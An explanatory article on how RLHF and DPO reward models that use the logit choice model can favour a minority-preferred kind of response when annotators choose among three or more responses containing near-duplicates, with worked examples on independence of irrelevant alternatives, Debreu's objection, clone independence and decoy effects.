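# Perverse incentives in RLHF when annotators choose among more than two responses

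## How a reward model learns from people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices among candidate responses. If each annotator compares two responses and most annotators prefer one kind, RLHF rewards that kind. But if every query includes two more responses of the favoured kind, training can start to reward the other kind, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect in *RLHF and IIA* and traced it to the formula standard RLHF uses to turn choices into rewards.

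### The steps of RLHF

A language model first learns to imitate a very large body of text, and developers usually then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. RLHF starts from the resulting model and uses annotators' responses to queries. A query is a prompt with a set of responses, usually written by the model itself. The annotator either picks one response or ranks them.

Developers could instead ask people to give each response a mark. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried this early on and found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, while comparisons turned out almost as useful in synthetic tests. So they asked for choices. Their procedure, one of the first to apply the method to a pretrained language model, ran as follows:

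1. The starting model writes four responses to each prompt, and a person picks the best.
2. The developers train a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score, to predict those picks.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that earn high scores. In this role the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule for producing responses.
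4. In some runs they keep collecting choices on the policy's newer responses and retrain the reward model along the way.

When a model was tuned on 5,000 such choices to continue text in a given style, people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same sequence as standard, but notes that production teams rarely run it just once and keep updating the preference data and the reward model. The mix of responses in the queries can therefore shift as the policy changes.

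The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. Its input is the prompt and one response, so the score does not depend on anything else the annotator saw, including the other responses.

### The logit model

Annotators supply picks and the reward model supplies scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Such a rule is a choice model: a formula for the probability that each response in a query gets picked. Standard RLHF uses the logit model, in which that probability is proportional to the exponential of the response's score. Write Y for the set of responses in the query and r(y) for the score of response y. Then

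P(y picked from Y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over every response y′ in Y. Three responses with scores of 0, 0 and 0.69 have exponentials of 1, 1 and 2, so the model predicts picks of 25%, 25% and 50%.

The logit formula gives exactly the share of people who would pick each response if they chose as follows. Everyone starts with the same basic score for each response. Each person then adds a random amount to each score, drawn independently from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the highest total.

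In this formula, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between scores affect them. The ratio of two responses' probabilities depends only on their scores, not on the other responses in the query. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the picks in the data become as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the cross-entropy loss,

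L(r) = −Σ ln P(y picked from Y),

where this sum runs over all the queries in the data and y is the response that the annotator picked. The loss works for queries of any size. If many people answer the same query and the scores are free to take any value, the loss reaches its minimum when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares of picks. A real reward model has to serve millions of prompts with one set of parameters and will not match every share exactly, but the loss pulls it in that direction.

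With two responses the logit model becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y1 picked from {y1, y2}) = exp(r(y1)) / (exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2)))).

If 60% of annotators pick y1, the scores that fit best differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 in favour of y1.

For a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model applies the logit model over and over. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on down the list. For three responses,

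P(y1 over y2 over y3) = exp(r(y1)) / (exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2)) + exp(r(y3))) × exp(r(y2)) / (exp(r(y2)) + exp(r(y3))).

The first factor is the probability that the annotator chooses the top-ranked response as the best of all three. A ranking therefore begins with a choice among more than two responses, however the developers use the rest of it.

### Training the policy, in two steps or in one

Once the reward model is in place, the policy trains to maximise

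average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π0),

where π is the policy, π0 is the starting model, and the average runs over the responses that the policy writes. The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over those same responses of ln(π(y)/π0(y)). It is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would seldom have written. The number β sets the price of drifting away.

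Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and to keep the output varied. In their style tasks, annotators judged only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

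Small differences in reward can produce large differences in output. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often and 60% of people prefer the first, so that the reward gap is about 0.405. With a β of 0.1, the default that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the first response becomes exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely as the second. A 60–40 split in people's preferences becomes a split of about 98–2 in the output. If the gap had the opposite sign, the less popular response would be favoured by the same ratio. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow large once a policy optimises against it.

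Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the fitting of the reward model and the training of the policy. It uses the exact solution in reverse. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the best policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z,

where Z depends on the prompt but not on the response. Put this expression into the logit formula and Z drops out, since it adds the same amount to every score. What remains is

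P(y picked from Y) = (π(y)/π0(y))^β / Σ (π(y′)/π0(y′))^β,

in which the policy's own probabilities have taken the place of the scores. Developers can now train the policy on the choices directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the loss for pairs and for full rankings. Xu and colleagues wrote it for a single pick from any number of responses and proved that, whenever the reward-model loss has a minimum, DPO and the two-step method have the same optimal policy. DPO is simpler to run, but it rests on the same choice model and shares its faults.

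### Pairs, single picks and rankings

Depending on the query, annotators pick the better of two responses, pick the best of several, or rank them all. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) also covers the case in which annotators rank only their top few.

One reason to show annotators more than two responses is to save labour. An annotator has to read and understand the prompt before judging any response, and Ziegler and colleagues used four responses per query to spread that work. A ranking provides even more comparisons, since ranking five responses settles ten pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) summarises some statistical theory that also supports long lists. Given enough data, fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings estimates the rewards more precisely than splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting those. That result assumes that people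 choose as the Plackett–Luce model describes.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ranking provides richer information than pairwise comparison but is more work for annotators. Katkuri and colleagues say pairs are popular partly because people struggle to order several candidates whose differences are subtle.

Some products already give people more than two responses to choose from. Xu and colleagues give the example of a human agent who helps customers by text while a language model suggests several messages. The agent sends one of them or writes something else, and the choice becomes training data for better suggestions. A developer who wants to learn from these choices has to use them in the form the product produces.

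### Practice in 2025 and 2026

When people do the choosing, they still usually compare two responses. Halpern and colleagues say such comparisons are typical of standard pipelines and that developers often convert rankings into pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise treats pairwise labels, the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty as the standard formulation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked several responses per prompt and the developers converted each ranking into all its pairs, a step that itself affects the reward. Tang and Feng report that another reduction is common in academic work, in which a reward model scores several responses and the researchers keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

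Much of the choosing, though, no longer involves people. The DPO data for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) came from two main sources. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged 125,000 of the response pairs. For another 125,000, the developers paired a response from a large Qwen model with one from a far smaller Qwen model and counted the larger model's response as the chosen one, without using a judge. Another 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations.

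NVIDIA has trained recent models by generating many responses to each prompt and comparing them two at a time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training with 16 responses per prompt and an AI judge. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls to the judge, so the developers arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), they went back to comparing every pair to get a better training signal.

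Other systems put more than two responses into one query. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for prompts with images and video on 436,000 preference samples, of which 35.1% had more than two ranked responses. Their loss is the cross-entropy loss given above, applied to the best response in each set. Unlike the usual reward model, theirs takes in all the responses together, so a response's score can depend on the ones listed before it. Katkuri and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed, and fitted a Plackett–Luce reward model to the rankings. Their best configuration reached a mean success rate of 86%. They point out that comparing pairs saved human effort, whereas a model can rank a whole set in one call and do so thousands of times without tiring.

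Some systems judge responses jointly without fitting a logit model. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), an AI judge sorts all the responses that pass a correctness check into tiers, with ties allowed, and each response's reward is based on the share of the others it beats. If the judge puts A first, ties B and C for second, and puts D last, the raw rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This method doesn't fit scores to choice probabilities, so the failure that Xu and colleagues described does not carry over in the same form. That failure is directly relevant to systems that use the cross-entropy loss to fit picks or rankings from sets of three or more responses, as the last two reward models do.

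*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which builds rewards for long-form writing by comparing responses within a group, lists sensitivity to presentation order and length among the known problems with AI judges. These are biases in the choices themselves, whereas the fault in the logit model can arise even when the person or AI judge is unbiased.

### Annotators who disagree

It does need disagreement, which is common. When Ziegler and his co-authors answered their own four-response queries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators on 38% of sentiment queries and 46% of summary queries.

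The logit model treats all such disagreement as noise around a shared score. Halpern and colleagues describe this as assuming that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are imperfect readings of one underlying truth. That may be a fair description when an annotator is tired or two responses are nearly equal in merit. It fits less well when people want different things and would still disagree however carefully they read.

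Xu and colleagues therefore divide a population into annotator types, which are groups of people with the same preferences. Each type makes up a certain share of the population and has its own reward for every response. Given a query, a person picks the response with the highest reward for their type, choosing at random if several tie. In their example, the population consists of conservatives and liberals, who each value political commentary from their own side and get nothing from the other side's. Real readers are more complicated, but this simple model makes it easy to see which kind of commentary more people want.

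The standard example, from the same paper, has two types of annotator and two kinds of response. Kind 1 might be detailed answers and kind 2 short ones. One type, 60% of the annotators, wants kind 1, and the other 40% want kind 2. Annotators have no preference between responses of the same kind. Each query contains the same three responses: y1 and y2 are of kind 1, and y3 is of kind 2.

The 60% who want kind 1 like y1 and y2 equally, so half of them pick each, and each is chosen with probability 30%. The 40% who want kind 2 all pick y3, the only response of that kind, so it is chosen with probability 40%.

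| Response | Kind | Who picks it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | half of the 60% | 0.3 |
| y2 | 1 | the other half | 0.3 |
| y3 | 2 | all of the 40% | 0.4 |

If the query contained only y1 and y3, annotators would choose them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. When y2 is also included, responses of kind 1 still get 60% of the picks, but y3 gets more picks than any other single response.

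## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicate responses

In the standard example, annotators choose y1 1.5 times as often as y3 when the query contains only those two responses, but only 0.75 times as often once y2 is added. The logit model can't produce both ratios with any one set of scores, because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps the ratio constant when a response is added.

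### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced this assumption in the late 1950s under the name of the choice axiom. Take a set of options A and a smaller set B made up of some of them. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) set it out in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, the axiom is

P(a chosen from A) = P(something in B chosen from A) × P(a chosen from B).

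Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability that a diner orders salmon from a full menu A is the probability that they order any fish from A, times the probability that they order salmon from a menu B containing only the fish. The same equation holds for any smaller menu B drawn from A. When B has just two options, dividing one option's equation by the other's cancels the probability of choosing something in B from A. The ratio of the two options' probabilities is therefore the same in A as in B, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

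The logit model has this property. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the query, then

P(y1 picked from Y) / P(y3 picked from Y) = (exp(r(y1)) / S) / (exp(r(y3)) / S)

= exp(r(y1) − r(y3)).

The other responses enter only through S, which cancels.

Luce also proved the reverse. If every option has some chance of winning against every other, choices that obey the axiom must follow the exponential formula for some set of scores. A developer who wants to drop IIA has to drop the logit model too.

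Random utility models assume that people add a random amount to each option's score and pick the highest total. According to Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, the logit is the only such model that satisfies IIA. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that when the random amounts are independent, several distributions give choices between pairs that agree with Luce's choice axiom, but only the Gumbel distribution still does so for choices among three.

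### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. People now usually tell the objection as a story about buses, but Debreu wrote about music (Blavatskyy, 2024, *Debreu's choice model*). In his example, quoted in *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019), a listener can choose among three recordings, one of Debussy's string quartet and two of Beethoven's eighth symphony, played by the same orchestra under different conductors. Offered the Debussy and one of the Beethoven recordings, the listener picks the Debussy with probability 3/5. Offered the two Beethoven recordings, the listener picks each half the time.

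Under IIA, the odds of choosing Debussy over either Beethoven recording must stay at 3 to 2. With all three on offer, the probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so the probability of Debussy falls to 3/7, or about 43%. Adding a second recording of the same symphony therefore switches the listener's preference from Debussy to Beethoven. Kruis and colleagues say one would instead expect Debussy to stay at 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings to get 1/5 each, and that comparable experiments have since borne this out.

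In the bus version, commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus starts running that differs only in colour. The share who drive should stay the same, and the blue bus should lose half its passengers to the red one. If half of the commuters drove before, the logit model instead predicts that a third will drive now. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) calls this error option splitting.

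The arithmetic is the same for Debreu's listener, one person whose choice varies from one occasion to the next, and for the commuters, many people who may each repeat their own choice every day.

### Dog, cat and feline

Xu and colleagues applied the objection to text. In their example, a language model guesses a person's favourite pet, and the possible responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Cat lovers don't mind whether the model says "cat" or "feline", and choose between them at random.

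| Query and source of the probabilities | dog | cat | feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat: logit model and people agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| all three: logit model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| all three: what people choose | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The ratio of "dog" choices to "cat" choices is 1 in the first row and 2 in the last, so people's choices violate IIA. The logit model wrongly assumes that the random amounts for "cat" and "feline" are independent, which gives cats two chances to beat dogs. People who like cats like both responses for the same reason, so adding "feline" doesn't give cats an extra chance.

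Comparisons between pairs can't reveal this mistake. People split evenly on every pair drawn from "dog", "cat" and "feline". They would also split evenly on every pair drawn from "dog", "parrot" and "rabbit" if the three animals were equally popular, and in that case one third each would be the right prediction for the full set. Only a query with all three responses can distinguish the two situations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a general version of this for a model in which people's rewards for different responses follow correlated normal distributions. Pairwise choices are never enough to recover the correlations, but choices from sets of three are. Multi-response queries therefore contain information about which responses resemble each other, but the logit model can't represent it.

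### Do preferences over text violate IIA?

Xu and colleagues argue that annotators' choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their argument rests on three premises: annotators want different things, a text has many near-equivalent wordings, and an annotator is roughly indifferent among those wordings. If all three hold, adding a near-duplicate of one response splits the choices of the annotators who want that kind of response, while a rival response keeps all of its supporters. This changes how often annotators choose the original response relative to its rival. Xu and colleagues support the premises with examples but didn't measure them in human annotators.

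Near-duplicates do no harm when annotators agree. If every annotator wants kind 1, they never pick y3 when y1 or y2 is available, and they divide their picks between y1 and y2 when both are. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when they can be described as keeping only the options ranked highest by a single preference and breaking ties among them according to fixed weights. The logit model can't give y3 a probability of exactly zero, but training will correctly keep lowering its score relative to the others.

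Some disagreement is also harmless. Suppose annotators all have the same taste but skim the responses, and so misjudge each one by a separate random amount. A second copy of a response then gets a second chance of being overrated, and if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the logit model describes the choices correctly. IIA fails when the variation affects near-duplicates together, as when a taste for brevity raises every short answer at once. Such variation can occur within one person, since Debreu's listener could be in the mood for Beethoven on some days and Debussy on others. The agreement rates that Ziegler and his co-authors reported show that annotators often choose differently, but not how much of that comes from varying tastes and how much from carelessness.

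Almost any response has many possible near-duplicates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of replacing one adjective with a synonym. For a particular query, near-duplicates matter only if they appear side by side. Developers often sample all the responses from one model, so this is likely for a short factual question and less likely for a request to write a poem. Similar wording alone doesn't make two responses near-duplicates, since deleting "not" from an answer changes one word but reverses the meaning. Procaccia and colleagues therefore require both that two responses be close on some measure of distance and that all annotators value them very similarly.

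A third response that isn't a near-duplicate can leave the ratio of y1 picks to y3 picks unchanged. Suppose the third response is a table, while y1 and y3 are prose, and it attracts a quarter of the people who would have picked y1 and a quarter of those who would have picked y3. The shares become 45% for y1, 30% for y3 and 25% for the table, so y1 still gets 1.5 times as many picks as y3. If the table appeals mainly to people who like short answers, the ratio will shift somewhat. Similarity is a matter of degree, and a near-duplicate is the extreme case, in which the new response takes all its picks from one of the other two.

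IIA fails even without the premise about indifference, which looks the weakest because readers usually have at least a slight preference between two texts. In a pair, y1 and y2 each beat y3 by 60 to 40. When all three are shown, y1 and y2 together get 60%, however unevenly they share it, as long as the 60% who want kind 1 always pick a response of that kind. IIA requires the pairwise ratios to stay the same, so with y3 still at 40%, y1 and y2 would need 60% each, and the three shares would add up to 160%. Indifference affects how y1 and y2 divide their 60%. With an even split, each gets 30% and falls behind y3. If three quarters of the 60% preferred y1, it would get 45% and stay ahead.

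Xu and colleagues tested the pattern by having GPT-4 simulate annotators choosing among answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They told it to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It picked a more informative answer in about 70% of queries, whether one or three were offered alongside a single concise answer. Under IIA, going from one to three would have raised that share to 87.5%, since three answers that each beat the concise one by 7 to 3 make the odds 21 to 3. The result clearly violates IIA, but the researchers created the disagreement through their instructions, and near-duplicates are most common on short factual questions like this one. The experiment doesn't show how people choose, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which many datasets did not satisfy IIA.

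### The dichotomy model

The standard example is a case of what Xu and colleagues call the dichotomy model, in which there are two annotator types and every possible response belongs to one of two kinds. A person gets a reward of 1 from any response of the kind they want and 0 from any other. If a query contains both kinds, the probability of a pick is

P(y picked from Y) = (share of people who want y's kind) / (number of responses of y's kind in Y).

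If all the responses are of one kind, the people who wanted the other kind find nothing they like, and pick at random.

In this simplified model, nobody wants an answer of medium length, a clear detailed answer is worth no more than a rambling one, and annotators never make mistakes. Xu and colleagues say they crafted it to make the problem easy to see, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is in real data.

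IIA also fails when annotators don't always choose the kind of response they prefer. Xu and colleagues describe a softer version of the model in which each type of annotator follows a logit model with its own scores. Suppose every annotator scores their preferred kind 3 points above the other kind, so that they pick it about 95% of the time when offered one of each. With the same 60–40 population, y1 beats y3 by about 59% to 41% when only those two are offered. Adding y2 changes the shares to about 31% for y1, 31% for y2 and 38% for y3, so the ratio of y1 to y3 falls from 1.44 to 0.82.

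Xu and colleagues list these softer models among those that satisfy IIA, but in general that is true only when all annotators are of one type. When there are several types, the population's average choice probabilities usually violate IIA, even if each annotator follows the logit model and so satisfies IIA individually.

### The condition of the same name in social choice

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, say that RLHF is not independent of irrelevant alternatives, while Xu and colleagues say that RLHF assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. Both statements are correct because they are about different conditions.

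Maura-Rivero and colleagues use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean the condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A voting rule satisfies this condition if how it ranks a against b depends only on how each person ranks a against b. The condition does not involve choice probabilities.

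In one example, five people choose between colours. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. Then green becomes an option. The first two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. RLHF on pairwise comparisons behaves much like the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red now wins, although three of the five people still prefer blue to red.

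Strictly, Arrow's condition compares different rankings of the same options, and the example works that way too. If all five people put green last, blue beats red by 8 points to 7. If the two who like red best then move green above blue, blue drops to 6 points and loses to red, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Xu and colleagues criticise an assumption within the reward model that, once the scores are fixed, the predicted ratio between two responses' choice probabilities is the same in every query. Arrow's condition applies to the whole procedure that turns people's preferences into scores. In the standard example, making the reward model's assumption leads to a violation of Arrow's condition. The logit model does not allow y2 to change the ratio of y1 to y3, so the drop in y1's share lowers y1's score.

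People have long confused the two conditions, partly because Luce encouraged it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote him in 1977 describing his axiom as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. They also quote Ray, who in 1973 had put Luce's axiom in "a different category altogether". Their own theorem connects the axiom to another of Arrow's conditions, which requires a single chooser to pick consistently from larger and smaller sets, but that connection doesn't extend to voting rules.

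Violating Arrow's independence condition is weak evidence against a training method, because Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy it together with a few other mild requirements. Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoid this problem by using maximal lotteries, a rule that can choose at random and satisfies a probabilistic form of the condition.

### Independence of clones

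A more modest requirement is independence of clones, which a voting rule satisfies if adding an option equivalent to an existing one leaves the outcome unchanged. Procaccia and colleagues trace it to a 1987 paper by Nicolaus Tideman. In elections, candidates are formally clones when every voter ranks them next to each other, even if voters prefer one clone to another.

By that definition, red and green in the five-person example are clones, because all five people rank green directly below red. So the example also shows that the Borda count isn't independent of clones, since adding green turned a loss for red into a win. In the standard example, by contrast, adding y2 hurts y1. A method that is sensitive to clones can err in either direction, depending on how it collects and counts people's choices.

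For RLHF, Procaccia and colleagues ask for robustness to approximate clones. If a developer adds a response very similar to an existing one, the reward function should not change much. This is stronger than Tideman's requirement in one respect, because the scores of all the responses must remain stable, not just the choice of winner.

Luce's IIA and independence of clones both limit how extra options affect choices, but they conflict in the pet example. When "feline" is added as a copy of "cat", IIA keeps the ratio of "dog" to "cat" at 1, so the probability of "dog" falls from one half to one third. Keeping the probability of "dog" at one half would require that ratio to change. A developer who wants near-duplicates not to matter should therefore want a model that doesn't satisfy Luce's IIA.

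### The decoy effect

An extra option can also change people's preferences, which stayed the same in the examples so far. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which people chose between $6 and a nice pen. In one group, 36% took the pen. A second group was also offered a less attractive pen, which 2% took, and the share who took the nice pen rose to 46%. This is the decoy effect, or attraction effect, in which a plainly inferior option makes a similar, better one more popular.

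The decoy effect violates Luce's IIA too, since the ratio of people choosing the nice pen to people choosing the money rose from 0.56 to about 0.88. It also violates a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Near-duplicates don't violate regularity, because adding "feline" to the query takes picks from "cat" and leaves "dog" unchanged. No mix of annotator types with fixed preferences could produce the pen result, because anyone who likes the nice pen best of three options still likes it best when one of the others is removed.

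Showing that annotators' choices violate IIA doesn't identify the cause. If an added response takes picks mostly from the response it resembles, the annotators may have stable tastes that differ from one another. If it increases the picks for that response, some annotators' preferences depend on what else is in the query, and a model with fixed annotator types will also mispredict their choices.

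## How the less preferred response gets the higher reward

In the standard example, y1 and y2 each get 30% of the picks and y3 gets 40%. The logit model fits these shares exactly when the exponentials of the three scores are in the ratio 3 to 3 to 4. If we set r(y1) and r(y2) to 0, then

r(y3) = ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288.

The reward model gives its highest score to the kind of response that 40% of people want. If the query had contained only y2 and y3, 60% of annotators would have picked y2, and the reward for kind 1 would have been higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(3/2), or about 0.405. Adding y1 lowers the reward for y2 relative to y3 by exactly ln 2, because it halves the number of annotators who pick y2 and doesn't change the number who pick y3.

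The same arithmetic works for any query that contains both kinds. If a fraction p of annotators want kind 1, and the query has k1 responses of kind 1 and k2 of kind 2, then the fitted scores differ by

r(kind 1) − r(kind 2) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(k1/k2).

The term ln(p/(1 − p)) is the score gap that comparing one response of each kind would produce. The term ln(k1/k2) depends only on how many responses of each kind are in the query. Kind 1 gets the lower score whenever p is less than k1/(k1 + k2), its share of the responses shown. In the standard example, 60% of people want kind 1, but two thirds of the responses are of that kind, so kind 1 gets the lower score.

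In effect, a response's fitted score measures how often people pick that individual response. Suppose a query has three detailed answers, one short answer and one table, and 50% of people want detail, 30% want brevity and 20% want a table. The three detailed answers split their 50%, so each gets about 17% of the picks, while the short answer gets 30% and the table gets 20%. The detailed answers therefore get the lowest scores, even though detail is the most popular choice.

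The slope of the loss with respect to a response's score is the predicted probability that annotators pick that response minus the observed share of times they do. If all the scores are zero when training begins, the model predicts one third for each response in the standard example. Annotators pick y1 and y2 less often than that, so training lowers both scores. They pick y3 more often, so training raises its score. The scores stop changing when the predictions match the observed shares.

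At that point the reward model fits its training data perfectly, so a developer can't detect the error from the loss. They would notice it only by testing the model on a different kind of query, such as a choice between y1 and y3 alone. The fitted scores predict that 3/7 of annotators, or about 43%, will pick y1 over y3, but the true figure is 60%.

The reversal can occur even when annotators don't follow their type perfectly. The softer version of the dichotomy model gives shares of about 31%, 31% and 38%, and fitting rewards to these still puts y3 ahead by about 0.20. The reversal depends more on how people divide their picks between y1 and y2. If three quarters of the 60% prefer y1, then y1 leads y3 by 0.12, while y2 trails y3 by 0.98.

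### From the reward to the policy

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the starting model π0 writes y1, y2 and y3 equally often, so that two thirds of its output is of kind 1. Suppose also that a reward model trained only on y2 and y3 gives y1 the same score as y2, since it has learned to recognise the kind. The two sorts of query then lead to these policies:

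| Training query | Score gap, kind 1 minus kind 2 | Kind 1 in the output, β = 1 | Kind 1 in the output, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y2 and y3 | +0.405 | 75% | 99% |
| y1, y2 and y3 | −0.288 | 60% | 10% |

With β at 1, training on all three responses lowers the share of kind 1 from 67% to 60%. The drop is easy to miss, and 60% is also the share of people who want that kind. With β at 0.1, the same scores produce a policy that writes the less popular kind nine times out of ten. The annotators, their preferences and the starting model are the same in both rows.

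DPO produces the same policies without a reward model. Its loss is lowest when the quantities (π(y)/π0(y))^β for the three responses are in the ratio 3 to 3 to 4. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the probability of y3, relative to y1, by a factor of (4/3)^(1/β), which is about 18 when β is 0.1. Developers have no scores to inspect during training, so the first visible symptom may be the change in the output.

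Once the gap in reward changes sign, a trained policy can switch from almost never choosing a response to almost always choosing it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found this in a simulation that used synthetic preferences among the colours in the earlier voting example. When the only options were red and blue, the RLHF policy gave red almost no probability, in line with the majority. When they added green, the policy gave red almost all the probability. A policy trained to follow a maximal lottery kept the probability of blue close to 1 in both cases. Green affects the reward differently from y2 in the standard example, but the jump in the policy's behaviour is similar.

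### When the responses come from a model

When developers sample responses from a model, the mix of response types varies from query to query. Xu and colleagues worked out when training fails in this setting.

They keep the dichotomy model, with a fraction p of annotators who want kind 1. Each query has n responses, all drawn independently from a policy that produces kind 1 with probability z. In the simplest case the reward model gives every response of a kind the same score, so there is only one number to learn, the gap d between the score for kind 1 and the score for kind 2. Xu and colleagues show in their Propositions 4 and 5 that, given enough data, training goes against kind 1 if

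p < F(z), where F(z) = (z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ).

F(z), the offered share of kind 1, is the average fraction of responses that are of kind 1 among queries that contain both kinds. Across all queries, this fraction averages z. A query consists entirely of kind 1 with probability zⁿ, so excluding those queries subtracts zⁿ and gives the numerator, z − zⁿ. Excluding queries made up entirely of kind 2 subtracts nothing, because they contain no responses of kind 1. The denominator is the probability that a query contains both kinds.

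The chosen share of kind 1 is the fraction of those queries in which annotators pick a response of that kind. In the dichotomy model, this share equals p, however many responses of each kind there are. Under the condition, kind 1 therefore gets the lower reward if annotators pick it less often than it appears in the queries.

For the proof, consider a query with k responses of kind 1 and n − k of kind 2. The logit model predicts that an annotator will pick kind 1 with probability

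k · exp(d) / (k · exp(d) + n − k).

If all the responses to a query are of one kind, the gap d has no effect on the prediction, so the query contains no information about d. Among the remaining queries, the slope of the loss with respect to d is the average predicted share for kind 1 minus its chosen share. When d is zero, the predicted share is k/n, the fraction of responses that are of kind 1. Its average is F(z), so the slope at zero is F(z) − p.

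Raising d always raises the predicted share, so the slope of the loss increases with d and the loss has a single minimum. If F(z) is greater than p, the slope at d = 0 is positive, so the minimum is at a negative d and the fitted reward favours kind 2. With limited data, the observed shares could reverse this inequality by chance, but the probability of that shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

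The result holds even if the reward model can give every response its own score. The best fit still gives equal scores to responses of the same kind, because they share queries with the same mix of other responses, on average, and annotators treat them alike.

In one example, each query gets three responses, 80% of the policy's responses are kind 1, and the population has the usual split of 60% and 40%.

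| Responses in the query | How often | Fraction of kind 1 shown | Picks for kind 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| three of kind 1 | 51.2% | all | all |
| two of kind 1, one of kind 2 | 38.4% | 2/3 | 60% |
| one of kind 1, two of kind 2 | 9.6% | 1/3 | 60% |
| three of kind 2 | 0.8% | none | none |

Just under half of the queries contain both kinds. In four fifths of those, two thirds of the responses are kind 1, as in the standard example, which lowers kind 1's reward. In the remaining fifth, two thirds are kind 2, which raises kind 1's reward. Kind 1's average share of the responses in these mixed queries is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, which equals the share of people who want kind 1. The two effects therefore cancel, and the reward model scores both kinds equally even though a clear majority prefers kind 1.

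### How large a majority can lose

With two responses per query, the formula gives one half for every value of z, since a pair that contains both kinds has one of each. The kind that more people want then always gets the higher reward, whatever policy wrote the responses. With three, the formula simplifies to

F(z) = (1 + z)/3,

which rises steadily from one third to two thirds as the policy writes more of kind 1.

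More generally, a query that contains both kinds has at most n − 1 responses of kind 1, so the offered share never exceeds (n − 1)/n. With three responses, kind 1 can lose only if its support is below two thirds. With four, the number Ziegler and colleagues showed their annotators, the limit is 75%, and with ten it is 90%. The offered share comes close to these limits only if the policy writes kind 1 almost all the time.

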